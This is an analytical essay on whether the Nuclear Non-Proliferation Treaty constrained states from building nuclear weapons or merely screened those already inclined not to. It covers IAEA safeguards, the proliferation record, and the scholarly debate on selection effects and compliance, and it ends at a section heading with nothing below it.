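# Whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Caused Nuclear Restraint or Merely Recorded It

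## What the treaty requires and what has to be explained

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. Five states that had already tested nuclear weapons may keep them under the treaty but must not help others get them. All other members promise not to acquire them. About 190 states belong to the treaty, and only nine states have nuclear weapons.

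Historians and political scientists agree on those facts but disagree about how they are connected. Some credit the treaty with stopping governments that would otherwise have built nuclear weapons. Others think most members had no plans for a bomb and gave up nothing by signing. Much of this disagreement depends on what the treaty requires of its members.

### What members promise and what they get

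The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, has eleven articles and two classes of member. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet that test. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has already built nuclear weapons. India, which exploded its first device in 1974, could therefore join only by disarming. These entry rules explain some of the close match between belonging to the treaty and having no bomb.

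The central promise is in Article II, where each non-nuclear member undertakes not to accept nuclear weapons, or control over them, from anyone; not to manufacture or otherwise acquire them; and not to seek or receive help in making them. The ban extends to "other nuclear explosive devices", so a member can't get around it by calling its bomb an engineering tool, as India did with its 1974 device. But Article II does not mention enriching uranium or separating plutonium, the two ways of making bomb fuel, and the treaty never defines "manufacture", so a member can get quite close to a weapon without clearly violating the article.

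Article III requires non-nuclear members to accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Each state negotiates its own agreement with the IAEA, and the agreement should take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. As of June 2025, three members were long past that deadline with no agreement in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Article III also bars members from supplying nuclear material, or specialized equipment for making it, to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards cover the material.

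In return, Article IV recognizes every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and know-how. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline.

Non-nuclear states also wanted security assurances. Kutchesfahani (2018), in *The NPT at 50*, notes that they pressed throughout the negotiations for guarantees against nuclear attack, but that the treaty contains no article offering any. A government that feared a nuclear-armed neighbor had to find protection elsewhere, usually in an alliance.

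### How a state may leave

Article X lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests". It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what those events are. Kutchesfahani explains that the drafters meant the notice period to give the Council time to act, and that the article sets no penalty for a state that leaves and then acquires nuclear weapons.

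North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal and carried it out. It gave notice in 1993, suspended the notice while it negotiated with the United States, and in 2003 declared that it was leaving immediately, arguing that all but one day of the three-month notice period had already run. It conducted its first nuclear test in 2006. Iran has debated leaving since military strikes on its nuclear facilities. According to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the country's supreme leader, urged the authorities to discuss withdrawal, while the foreign ministry's spokesman said nobody had communicated such a decision and Iran remained a party.

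Only one state has withdrawn from the treaty in more than fifty years, even though any member can leave on three months' notice. That right to leave seems to make the treaty a weak restraint on a government that has decided to build a bomb. The withdrawal record is consistent with two explanations. Withdrawals may be rare because leaving would make the whole world suspect a government of seeking a bomb, or because hardly any members wanted one enough to consider leaving.

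### How safeguards work

Building a nuclear bomb takes highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. So the IAEA mostly tracks the material, much as an auditor tracks a bank's money, and doesn't try to catch anyone assembling a weapon.

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the type that Article III calls for, a state declares all its nuclear material and the design of the facilities that handle it, keeps accounts and reports changes. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors check the accounts by counting fuel rods and containers, taking their own measurements and comparing the results with the declared figures. Between visits, they rely on tamper-proof seals and cameras.

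How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly someone could turn missing nuclear material into an explosive. IAEA training slides give a detection goal of one month for material that could go into a weapon more or less directly, such as separated plutonium, three months if that material is still inside radioactive spent fuel, and a year for material that would first need further enrichment or time in a reactor. The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which is 25 kilograms for weapons-grade uranium.

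The IAEA makes several kinds of visits. Ad hoc inspections typically check a state's first declaration. Routine inspections are the most common, and some are unannounced. The agency can carry out special inspections when it finds a state's information or explanations inadequate. Inspectors also visit plants being built or taken apart to see whether they match the declared design. Routine inspections are limited to agreed "strategic points" through which nuclear material should flow.

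Iraq showed how much inspectors could miss under that limit. It was an NPT member with a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, but after the 1991 Gulf War it turned out to have a large secret weapons program. Some of the work had gone on in buildings next to ones the IAEA was inspecting, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history of the negotiations that followed. The inspectors had been checking what Iraq declared, which did not include the program.

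The IAEA's governing board responded between 1991 and 1993 by affirming that the agency had to verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. A declaration is correct if the declared material is where the state says it is, and complete if the state has no other nuclear material. Inspectors needed new legal powers to check completeness, and in May 1997 the board approved a model text for them, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must report on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, and on its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may ask to see any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice but sometimes with only two. They can also take environmental samples away from declared locations to look for traces of unreported work.

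The Additional Protocol is voluntary. As of June 2025, 191 states had a safeguards agreement in force, and 47 of them had no Additional Protocol. Where a state has both, the IAEA may eventually reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (EEAS, 2026) put the number of states with this conclusion at 75, with evaluation still under way for another 63. Inspectors could not get into several Iranian facilities, so the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the material previously declared there, and the same statement expressed "grave concern" about this.

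Safeguards provide information. The IAEA describes them as an early warning mechanism and a trigger for responses by others. The agency cannot itself stop a government it catches in a violation.

### The record

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The dates below are for each state's first test, except for states that had the weapon before testing it or never openly tested one.

| State | First bomb | Relation to the treaty |
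|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Member since 1970 |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 1949 | Member since 1970 |
| Britain | 1952 | Member since 1970 |
| France | 1960 | Joined 1992 |
| China | 1964 | Joined 1992 |
| Israel | About 1967, by most estimates; no acknowledged test | Never joined |
| India | 1974 (first device); 1998 (declared weapons) | Never joined |
| Pakistan | Late 1980s, by most estimates; tested 1998 | Never joined |
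| North Korea | 2006 | Joined 1985, announced withdrawal 2003 |

Counting South Africa, ten states have built nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs in secret, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet warheads left on their territory in 1991 and gave them up, but they had not built them.

Six states got the bomb in the 22 years up to 1967, and four in the 56 years since the treaty entered into force, one of which later gave it up. The treaty may explain some of this drop, from about one state every four years to about one every fourteen. But the numbers are tiny, and much else changed in the same decades, including alliances, the market for nuclear technology and eventually the Cold War.

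Membership grew slowly at first. The treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states to enter into force. By 1977, Kutchesfahani reports, 99 states had ratified. Several of the states that mattered most joined late. Argentina and Brazil, whose nuclear programs had worried their neighbors, joined in 1995 and 1998, after South Africa, France and China. The treaty required its members to decide after twenty-five years on an extension, and in May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. By 2018 Kutchesfahani counted 190 members. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. South Sudan became independent in 2011 and has no significant nuclear program.

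According to Kutchesfahani, more than 50 states could have pursued a nuclear option but decided against it. That restraint needs explaining. "Restraint" here means only that a state did not build the bomb, whatever the reason.

### Degrees of closeness to a bomb

Some states can't be clearly classed as having or not having a weapons program, and arguments about the treaty often go wrong by assuming that every state can.

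Exploration means that a government studies whether to build nuclear weapons without committing to build them. Switzerland did this for years after the Second World War. Pursuit means an active, government-approved effort to build them, such as Iraq's before 1991. Possession means having at least one usable weapon, tested or not. South Africa possessed nuclear weapons in the 1980s, though it never openly tested one.

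Latency is the technical ability to build a weapon fairly quickly without having done so. A state can acquire it with no military purpose by running a large civilian nuclear industry. Japan is the usual example, since it can both enrich uranium and separate plutonium. When the IAEA plans inspections, its analysts make a related estimate of how long a state would take to get a significant quantity of weapon material by each available route. They class a route as "near term" if it would take two years or less. The estimate covers only the time needed to get the material, and a working weapon would take longer.

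These distinctions affect what anyone can claim for the treaty. Article II forbids possession and, on any sensible reading, pursuit. It doesn't clearly forbid exploration, and Article IV partly helps states become latent. The treaty could therefore stop a government from building a bomb and still leave it much better able to do so.

### What it would mean for the treaty to have caused restraint

A treaty *constrains* when it makes members act differently than they would have without it. It *screens* when it only separates the states that already meant to comply from those that did not. Either kind of treaty can have a perfect compliance rate. Suppose that, in a world of a hundred states, eighty join a treaty against the bomb and keep to it, while the other twenty stay out and arm. If none of the eighty ever wanted a bomb, the treaty has only screened, and it has had no effect on the number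 of bombs. If fifteen of the eighty did want one and inspections deterred them, the treaty has prevented fifteen nuclear-armed states.

The difference between members and non-members in the first of those worlds is a *selection effect*: it comes from who chose to join. Ruling it out requires a *counterfactual*, an account of what would have happened had the treaty, or a state's membership of it, not existed. Nobody can observe that directly, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from a Washington think tank, concedes before arguing that the treaty probably did help. People also have different counterfactuals in mind, which gives at least three questions:

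1. **Did membership change what a given member did?** The comparison is with the same state outside the treaty while the rest of the world stays as it was. Researchers can look for similar states that had not joined, or at one state before and after joining.
2. **Did the treaty's existence change the number of nuclear-armed states?** The comparison is with a world that has no NPT. There is only one history to work from, so the evidence has to come from documents, forecasts and argument about particular countries.
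3. **Did the treaty matter alone, or only as part of the wider nonproliferation regime?** The regime is the NPT together with safeguards, export controls and related agreements.

The effect of a state's own membership can differ from the treaty's effect on the number of nuclear-armed states. If a state stays unarmed because its rival joined the treaty and opened its plants to inspectors, the treaty's existence might have mattered a lot even though the state's own membership did nothing. If joining led a government to shut down a program that would have failed anyway, membership changed that government's behavior but not the number of nuclear-armed states.

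Kutchesfahani reports that President F. W. de Klerk regarded joining the treaty as a precondition for South Africa's return to international respectability. If so, the treaty influenced South Africa before it joined. A study that measured the treaty's effects only from accession would miss that influence and count South Africa as a country that had already decided to disarm.

The treaty's effect is hardest to separate from that of the wider nonproliferation regime. India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a reactor that Canada had supplied, and supplier states responded by coordinating their export controls through what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Those controls restrict states outside the treaty as well as members, and governments could have adopted them without the NPT. The IAEA dates from 1957 and was inspecting particular facilities and shipments before the treaty existed.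 But Article III obliges a state to open all its peaceful nuclear material to inspection, and it requires exporters to insist on safeguards. Some of the regime could therefore exist without the treaty, but how much is a matter of judgment.

Near-universal membership makes the treaty's effect harder to study. The only states now outside it are the four that never joined and North Korea, and all of them except South Sudan have nuclear weapons. This leaves almost no states to compare members with, so any statistical test has to rely heavily on the decades when many capable states were still deciding whether to join.

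## The view that the treaty recorded decisions already made

Nearly all non-nuclear members of the NPT have kept their promise not to build the bomb. Skeptics suspect that very few of them would have built one without the treaty.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made the general argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* Other scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties under little threat of punishment, and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion, arguing that states choose which treaties to make and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

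They compare this to a school board member judging whether cutting rehearsals by 75 percent has hurt her district's orchestras. She finds no more mistakes at their concerts than in a district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. The difficulty of the music corresponds to what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without the treaty.

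Treaties that demand larger changes in behavior should need more enforcement. In one model of two countries cutting tariffs, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the cuts get larger. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain one much above 37 percent. Arms control partly fits this pattern. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union left room for their arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 percent, roughly as both had planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and Japan, Italy and the United States all exceeded its limits on warships.

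The NPT's depth, meaning how much a member must change its behavior to comply, differs from member to member. Luxembourg did not have to change anything, while Iraq would have had to give up a weapons program, and it cheated. If a treaty with no penalties of its own were shallow for most members and deep for a few, most would comply and a few would cheat.

According to CSIS's summary, the political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1999 that the NPT is an effect of nonproliferation, not a cause of it. On this view, governments join because they already have little or no intention of building the bomb. Skeptics add that a government would disregard the treaty if it came to believe its security depended on nuclear weapons.

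### How large a gap selection can produce

In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein tried to measure selection in another treaty. She compares the usual evidence on compliance to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. If the sick take it and the healthy don't, comparing the two groups afterwards is weak evidence of the drug's effect.

Von Stein's test case was Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund treaty, in which governments promise not to restrict foreign-currency payments for purposes such as ordinary trade. The political scientist Beth Simmons had found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than non-signatories to impose restrictions. But von Stein noticed that the share of future signatories with restrictions dropped from 70 to 31 percent about four years before they signed. She then built a statistical model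 that allowed for unmeasured traits, such as a commitment to liberal economics, that might make a government more likely both to sign and to comply. In this model, selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the apparent effect of signing. Signatories were still 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the first year after lifting controls, but after that the effect almost vanished.

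An invented example shows how selection could affect figures on nuclear weapons. Suppose 80 of 100 states do not want the bomb, and 1 percent of those run a weapons program anyway, perhaps because a powerful general insists on it. The other 20 states want the bomb, and 30 percent of those run a program. Then a treaty that changes no state's behavior opens for signature. The signatories are 76 states that don't want the bomb and 4 that do.

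| | Don't want the bomb | Want the bomb | Expected programs | Share with a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 76 | 4 | 0.76 + 1.20 = 1.96 | about 2.5% |
| Non-members | 4 | 16 | 0.04 + 4.80 = 4.84 | about 24% |
| All states | 80 | 20 | 6.80 | 6.8% |

On this view, non-members are about ten times as likely as members to run a nuclear weapons program because the states that joined the treaty had already decided against one. The treaty has therefore prevented no programs, and the expected number would be 6.8 with or without it.

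Suppose the treaty does work, and inspections cut the rate of programs among the four members that want the bomb from 30 to 15 percent. The share of members with a program would fall to 1.7 percent, while the share of non-members would stay at 24 percent. Nobody could tell from those two percentages alone whether the treaty worked.

Ideally, researchers would compare members and non-members that wanted the bomb equally. Nobody has a list of the states that wanted it, so researchers estimate demand from factors such as rivalries and alliances, or pair members with non-members that looked equally likely to join, as Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu did.

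There is evidence that states with less to give up joined the NPT sooner. In his review of the research, *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, Potter (2010) singles out a study by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar of when states joined between 1968 and 2000. States in safe surroundings joined relatively quickly, as did those that would have struggled to build a bomb for technical or economic reasons. States that gave up more by renouncing the bomb tended to join late. The early members are therefore poor evidence that the treaty constrained anyone. The late joiners are more interesting, because they apparently had something to give up and joined anyway.

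### Why few governments may have wanted the bomb

If the treaty didn't hold most governments back, skeptics need another explanation for why so many states that could have pursued the bomb did not. Two books each offer one that relies little on the treaty.

Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) traces nuclear choices to what keeps a government in power. A weapons program can scare off investors and bring sanctions, so it threatens a governing coalition that depends on exports, foreign investment and loans more than one that relies on protected industries, the armed forces and nationalist feeling. Solingen compared nine states in East Asia and the Middle East and found that this difference largely accounted for their choices. According to Potter, she also found that most decisions to stay non-nuclear, including those of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, came before the decision to ratify the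 NPT. Membership did not stop Iran, Iraq, Libya or North Korea from pursuing weapons.

Potter's research on the former Soviet republics that inherited warheads gives her theory qualified support. Ukraine fits it best. Its leaders worried mainly about economic collapse and separatism in Crimea, and nuclear weapons would have helped with neither. They also saw that access to foreign money and technology depended on giving up the warheads. The link was weaker in Kazakhstan. The theory fits Belarus worst, because its leader, Stanislav Shushkevich, was a nuclear physicist who considered the weapons immoral and unnecessary. Potter judged the NPT a secondary influence in all three countries.

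But a weapons program has an economic cost only because foreign governments, suppliers and lenders impose one, and the treaty gives them a reason to. American officials told Kazakhstan that the future of its civilian nuclear program depended on its staying non-nuclear, a condition that closely resembles the NPT's bargain. Potter notes that advocates of restraint in several countries, typically the outward-looking elites that Solingen writes about, have used that bargain effectively. If so, some of the restraint that Solingen attributes to economic interest may be due to the treaty.

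Jacques Hymans's *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) examines leaders' conceptions of national identity, meaning what they think their nation stands for and how it compares with others. Most such conceptions give a leader no strong reason to pursue a project as costly and uncertain as a bomb. The exception is the "oppositional nationalist", who sees the nation as in conflict with an enemy and at least that enemy's equal. Fear and pride together push such leaders toward the bomb, but Hymans thinks they are rare. In his view, the treaty looks successful mainly because "few state leaders have desired the things it prohibits".

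Hymans also argues that if the nonproliferation regime had been so important, there should have been far more proliferation before it existed. This seems weaker than his main argument, because more states got the bomb in the two decades or so before the treaty than in the half century since, even though far fewer countries then had the industry to build one.

Potter objects that both authors' evidence comes from just 13 states, and he would find the case more convincing if it drew on a broader set of countries from the years since the treaty. It is also hard to tell what leaders wanted without looking at what they did, but a theory that infers the wish for a bomb from the pursuit of one would be circular. Hymans tries to avoid this by judging leaders' conceptions of the nation from their public statements about it rather than their nuclear policies.

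### South Africa, Argentina and Brazil

F. W. de Klerk, who became president of South Africa in 1989, had the country's bombs dismantled before it joined the treaty. He did not publicly admit until 1993 that the weapons had existed. By the time he took office, Cuba had agreed to pull its troops out of Angola, where South Africa had been fighting, and white minority rule was nearing its end. Skeptics argue that South Africa no longer had reasons to keep a bomb, and that joining the treaty recorded a decision it had already made.

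Argentina and Brazil never built a bomb, and it is unclear how seriously their military governments meant to. Adam Scheinman (2021) calls their weapons programs "presumed" and says both countries gave them up in 1991, after returning to civilian rule. Military rule had ended in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and the new governments gradually began showing each other their nuclear plants. In 1991 they formally renounced nuclear explosives and created a joint agency to inspect each other's material. Both had long denounced the NPT as unfair to states without the bomb, and they joined it only some years later.

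Argentina and Brazil had therefore shown restraint and accepted inspections years before they joined the treaty, so joining can't have caused either. Solingen doesn't think security guarantees explain these cases either, since she finds that the lack of one played no role in any of the three countries' decisions.

The treaty's existence could still have mattered. De Klerk wanted the respectability that came with membership, so the treaty may have influenced him before South Africa joined. That is harder to argue for Argentina and Brazil, which were rejecting the treaty at the time. But in December 1991 they agreed to IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, the standard that Article III sets for members. Potter considers it extremely doubtful that such strict safeguards would have developed worldwide without the NPT.

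Lawrence Scheinman, a specialist on the nonproliferation regime, found in 1990 that something other than the NPT could explain the decision "in virtually every case". He still considered the treaty necessary, though not sufficient, for nonproliferation. These judgments are compatible because a government can have good domestic reasons to give up a program and still find it easier to act on them when there is a treaty to join.

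### Whether a treaty can do both

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied to von Stein in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, published in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*. They argue that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. Ratification takes political effort, so mostly governments that intend to comply will ratify. But a government that has staked its reputation on a promise will also try harder to comply than one in the same position that promised nothing. Even if NPT members had no wish for the bomb when they joined, they might have wanted it decades later, under new leaders or next to a new rival.

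They also deny that compliance before signing counts against a treaty. A government may change its policy early to be sure it can keep its promise, in which case the early change is part of the treaty's effect. De Klerk's disarmament could be an example. Von Stein had foreseen this objection. She pointed out that long before signing, the IMF's eventual signatories restricted payments less than the states that never signed, which looks more like a lasting difference between governments than preparation for a treaty.

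The two sides also disagree about the statistics. Simmons and Hopkins found that one variable in von Stein's model almost perfectly identified states that had already signed, so her estimates would not converge on the right answer even with unlimited data. Most of the gap between her results and Simmons's came from other modeling choices, such as how they accounted for the time since a state's last restriction. With those choices held fixed, allowing for selection lowered the estimated first-year effect only from about 14 points to 10.

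When they instead matched signatories with similar non-signatories, they estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by about 24 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 43 points. Matching can't remove differences that nobody has measured. Their reply makes a constraining effect plausible, but the size of that effect remains very uncertain.

Neither result applies easily to nuclear weapons. The IMF usually urged governments to sign only after they had lifted most of their restrictions, so it screened applicants in advance. Nobody similarly checked whether states joining the NPT wanted the bomb, and Iraq and Libya were both able to join.

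Even a treaty that only screens can be useful to its members. Von Stein suggests that Article VIII helps markets identify governments that are likely to keep their payments open. In the 100-state example, a government that knows nothing about its neighbor should estimate a 20 percent chance that the neighbor wants the bomb. If the neighbor joins, the chance drops to 5 percent (4 of 80 members), and if it stays out, the chance rises to 80 percent (16 of 20 non-members). A government that would build a bomb only out of fear of its neighbor might therefore decide not to, even though the treaty did not change the neighbor's plans.

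This signal weakens as more states join. If all 100 were members, the chance that a given member wanted the bomb would be 20 percent, the same as before the treaty. Nearly every state now belongs to the NPT, so a government can learn little about its neighbor from membership alone and has to rely mostly on what inspectors find.

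## The view that the treaty changed what its members did

Some scholars and officials, whom CSIS calls "NPT optimists", think the treaty kept certain governments from building a bomb. They can accept that most members never wanted one, but they have to explain how a treaty with no penalties of its own could change what the others did.

The treaty could have changed what its members did in four main ways. Inspections make a secret program more likely to be discovered. A government that can see that its neighbors have no bomb has less need for one. Membership brings benefits that a government would lose by changing its mind later. And the treaty gives people inside the country, such as the managers of its nuclear power stations, a reason to oppose a weapons program.

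### Inspections and the temptation to cheat

Some treaties don't need inspectors. When a government breaks a trade agreement by blocking imports, foreign exporters notice at once and complain to their own governments. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where the victims of cheating are other states. These states badly want to know about cheating, but they usually feel no effect unless the cheater tests a bomb. Governments keep such work secret even from their own citizens, as South Africa did for about twenty years. Because states can't easily detect violations themselves, they pay the IAEA to look on behalf of all of them.

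Dai explains why states agreed to central inspections, but not whether inspections deter anyone. A simple model shows when they would. Suppose a member is considering a secret weapons program. Let V be what the bomb would be worth to its government, C what the government would lose if other states discovered the program, and p the chance that they discover it in time to stop it. If compliance counts as zero, the government gains from cheating when

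(1 − p)V > pC

Take V = 10 and C = 20, in arbitrary units. If p is 0.2, which might be what foreign spy agencies could manage on their own, the government expects to gain 8 and lose 4, so it comes out 4 ahead. If inspectors raise p to 0.5, it expects to gain 5 and lose 10, and cheating costs it 5. The same change has a different effect on governments that want the bomb less or more:

| Value of the bomb (V) | Net gain from cheating at p = 0.2 | Net gain from cheating at p = 0.5 |
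|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.4 | −9 |
| 10 | +4 | −5 |
| 40 | +28 | +10 |

Inspections change the decision only of a government that moderately wants a bomb. A government that barely wants one would have complied anyway, and a government that wants one desperately cheats either way. With the penalty for being caught, C, at 20, raising the chance of detection, p, from 0.2 to 0.5 matters only to governments that value the bomb at between 5 and 20. Skeptics and optimists could both accept this model, but they disagree about how many governments were ever in that middle range.

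Detection also needs a response, because if C is zero, a government gains from trying unless discovery is certain. Discovery must also come early enough, which is why *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, lists timeliness alongside detection and response among the things that may make such an agreement viable.

Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that people who call North Korea a failure of the treaty are judging it by the wrong standard. Neither the treaty nor the IAEA can punish cheating, so both should be judged by whether they detect it. They did expose North Korea's violations, which gave other governments grounds for action at the UN and for the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal between North Korea and the United States. Peh and Park also think detection helps sustain the threat of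 punishment. States comply partly because they expect cheating to be punished, but punishment is practical only while few states cheat, and good information makes it easier to punish the first few.

This seems right about what inspectors can do, but it is a weak test of whether a treaty works. A treaty would pass even if all its members cheated, as long as inspectors caught every one of them. In the model's terms, p for North Korea eventually rose close to 1, but North Korea built the bomb anyway because the response was too weak to outweigh the bomb's value to it.

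### How membership could change the stakes

The treaty could also change V and C. In 1962 the UN Secretary-General asked governments on what conditions they would give up the right to nuclear weapons. Most of the 62 that replied said they would do so only if their neighbors did too, according to *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* (Kaplow 2014). For such a government, much of V comes from fear of its neighbors. Suppose it values the bomb at 40 when it suspects its neighbor of building one, and at 10 once inspectors have satisfied it that the neighbor isn't. If p is 0.5 and C is 20, its gain of 10 from cheating becomes a loss of 5, even though inspections in its own country haven't changed.

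This works only if the government believes the inspectors. It also assumes that the government would want a bomb out of fear. A government that wants to dominate its neighbors might value a bomb more if none of them had one.

Lee and Nacht (2020), in *Challenges to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, model a government that can comply, cheat, or stay outside the treaty and build a bomb. One benefit of complying is that some nuclear-armed states have promised not to use nuclear weapons against members. The United States said in 2018 that it would not use them against non-nuclear states in full compliance. Such a promise should lower V, at least for a government that believes it. Members also get help with nuclear energy, and perhaps more foreign investment. Lee and Nacht point out that a country rich in other fuels will care less about the help with energy.

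In their model a cheater enjoys the benefits of membership until someone discovers the program, so C should include the loss of those benefits. Suppose p is 0.3 and V is 10. With C at 20, cheating brings a gain of 1. If the government would also lose foreign reactors and loans worth 10, C rises to 30 and cheating brings a loss of 2. The loss from reversal probably grows with time, since a country that has built its power stations around imported reactors and fuel has more to lose than one that joined last year. Simmons and Hopkins's point about reputation also applies, because a government that has promised not to build a bomb faces consequences for breaking its word as well as for the bomb.

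But deeper involvement can also lower C. In *Enforcement*, a chapter of his book *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow finds that violators are less likely to face costly punishment the more involved they are in nonproliferation agreements. Other governments use a violator's memberships to judge its intentions, and a state that has joined many agreements looks less dangerous and easier to bring back into line.

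The argument about domestic groups is weaker. Duck of Minerva (2013), a blog on world politics, describes the general idea that institutions work by mobilizing people at home who favor compliance, since few governments can ignore domestic pressure entirely. A nuclear utility that depends on imported fuel, for example, has an interest in its government's good standing. But those who stand to lose can organize too, and the blog credits the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin with drawing attention to them. For nuclear weapons, they might include generals, weapons scientists and the nationalist coalitions that, in Lee and Nacht's account, resent rules they see as imposed from abroad. Exporters support trade agreements, but few companies have a direct stake in whether their country belongs to the NPT, and disarmament groups have often cared more about existing arsenals than about new ones.

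### How compliance could feed on itself

Scholars of international institutions would not have expected the NPT to work. It has no penalties or court, members can leave easily, and the secrecy of nuclear programs makes it hard to tell who is complying. It asks a lot of countries able to build a bomb and offers them rather vague promises in return. Experts have predicted its collapse for much of its history. Yet no more than six members have ever sought nuclear weapons at the same time.

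In *Compliance*, another chapter of the same book, Kaplow (2022) attributes this to the treaty's record. Each member is willing to comply only as long as others do. Governments can't know in advance how many will, so they judge by what has happened so far. A few years with little sign of cheating reassure them, and evidence of widespread cheating makes them more likely to cheat.

A government tolerates cheating by others only up to some threshold. Suppose four members could build a bomb. The first will tolerate no violators among the other members, the second one, the third two and the fourth three. While everybody complies, all four are content. Then a fifth member starts a weapons program for reasons of its own. The first government responds by starting a program too. Two violators are too many for the second government, and so on until all five are cheating. If the first government had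 tolerated one violator, none of the four would have followed the fifth. Kaplow thinks institutions can weaken this way until they exist only on paper, or build confidence in the same self-reinforcing way.

States that don't want a bomb are far from their thresholds and hardly react to bad news. The record should therefore matter most to the few members that could build a bomb and have some reason to. It should also matter more when inspections are good, because finding no violations means little if nobody was able to look.

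Kaplow's main example is Japan. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, several secret Japanese commissions studied the nuclear option, and Japanese officials warned the United States that more tests by India or others might lead Japan to want its own deterrent. A defense policy study reconsidered the question in 1994 and 1995 and concluded that nuclear weapons would not serve Japan's goals. Among the drawbacks, it listed the harm from a breakdown of the nonproliferation regime. This shows that Japanese planners took the treaty's survival into account, but it's harder to say how much that mattered compared with the American promise to defend Japan.

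### Kaplow's statistical test

Kaplow tested an earlier version of the argument in the 2014 paper. His data cover NPT members from 1968 to 2010, except the five that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. For each country in each year, about 5,000 observations in all, he recorded whether the country had an active weapons program. Apart from the five, he counts 16 states with active programs since 1968, nine of which belonged to the treaty at some point while their program was running.

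He measured the treaty's record by its trend, the change in the number of violators over three years. If five members were seeking weapons in a given year and three had been doing so three years earlier, the trend is +2. It ranged from −3 to +4 over the whole period. He then estimated how the trend related to a member's chance of having a weapons program, controlling for wealth, nuclear assistance from the IAEA, recent wars, rivals with nuclear programs, alliances with nuclear-armed states and, in some versions, how democratic the country was.

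Members were more likely to have weapons programs when the compliance record was worsening. In his three basic models, each extra violator in the trend roughly doubled the odds that a member had a program. For most members this made little difference, because their chances were tiny to begin with. For a state that resembled past violators, a change in the record from slightly improving to slightly worsening raised the probability of a program by about 25 percentage points.

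Members were also less likely to have programs in years when more of the membership was under full safeguards. The trend had no significant effect when inspections covered few members, but it could have a large effect once about a quarter of members accepted proper inspections, as the theory predicts.

Kaplow gave three reasons to doubt that this pattern is just fear of a neighbor's bomb, which needs no treaty. First, his analysis already controlled for rivals' weapons programs. Second, members were about 10 percentage points less likely than non-members to seek weapons when the compliance record was improving, but more than 25 points more likely when it was worsening. Fear alone should have affected both groups alike. Third, the result held when he counted only violators outside a state's own region, which would frighten it less.

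The third answer is the best one because it counts only violators in other regions, which excludes the state from its own trend. In the other results, Kaplow's count of violators includes the state whose behavior he is trying to explain. A member that starts a program therefore worsens the record, which automatically creates some association between the record and the state's behavior. This also biases the comparison with non-members, whose programs never enter the count.

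The evidence has two other weaknesses. The trend has the same value for every country in a given year, so the 5,000 observations contain only 43 yearly values of it. Events that affected many countries at once could also produce the same pattern. Kaplow notes that the 1990s were the only decade of the nuclear age in which no country started a weapons program, and that 51 countries joined the treaty in those years. He sees this as the treaty's success leading to further success. But the Cold War also ended then, which gave many governments less reason to want a bomb.

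The other weakness is in his results on alliances. Members with a defense pact with a nuclear-armed state were more likely to have a weapons program, the opposite of what protection should achieve, probably because threatened countries seek both allies and bombs. His models apparently don't control for how threatened a country felt, which is the most important thing for a test of the treaty to control for. The study makes it plausible that members close to seeking weapons paid attention to the treaty's record, but it can't show how many of them the treaty held back.

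### Weak inspections, no court and an open exit

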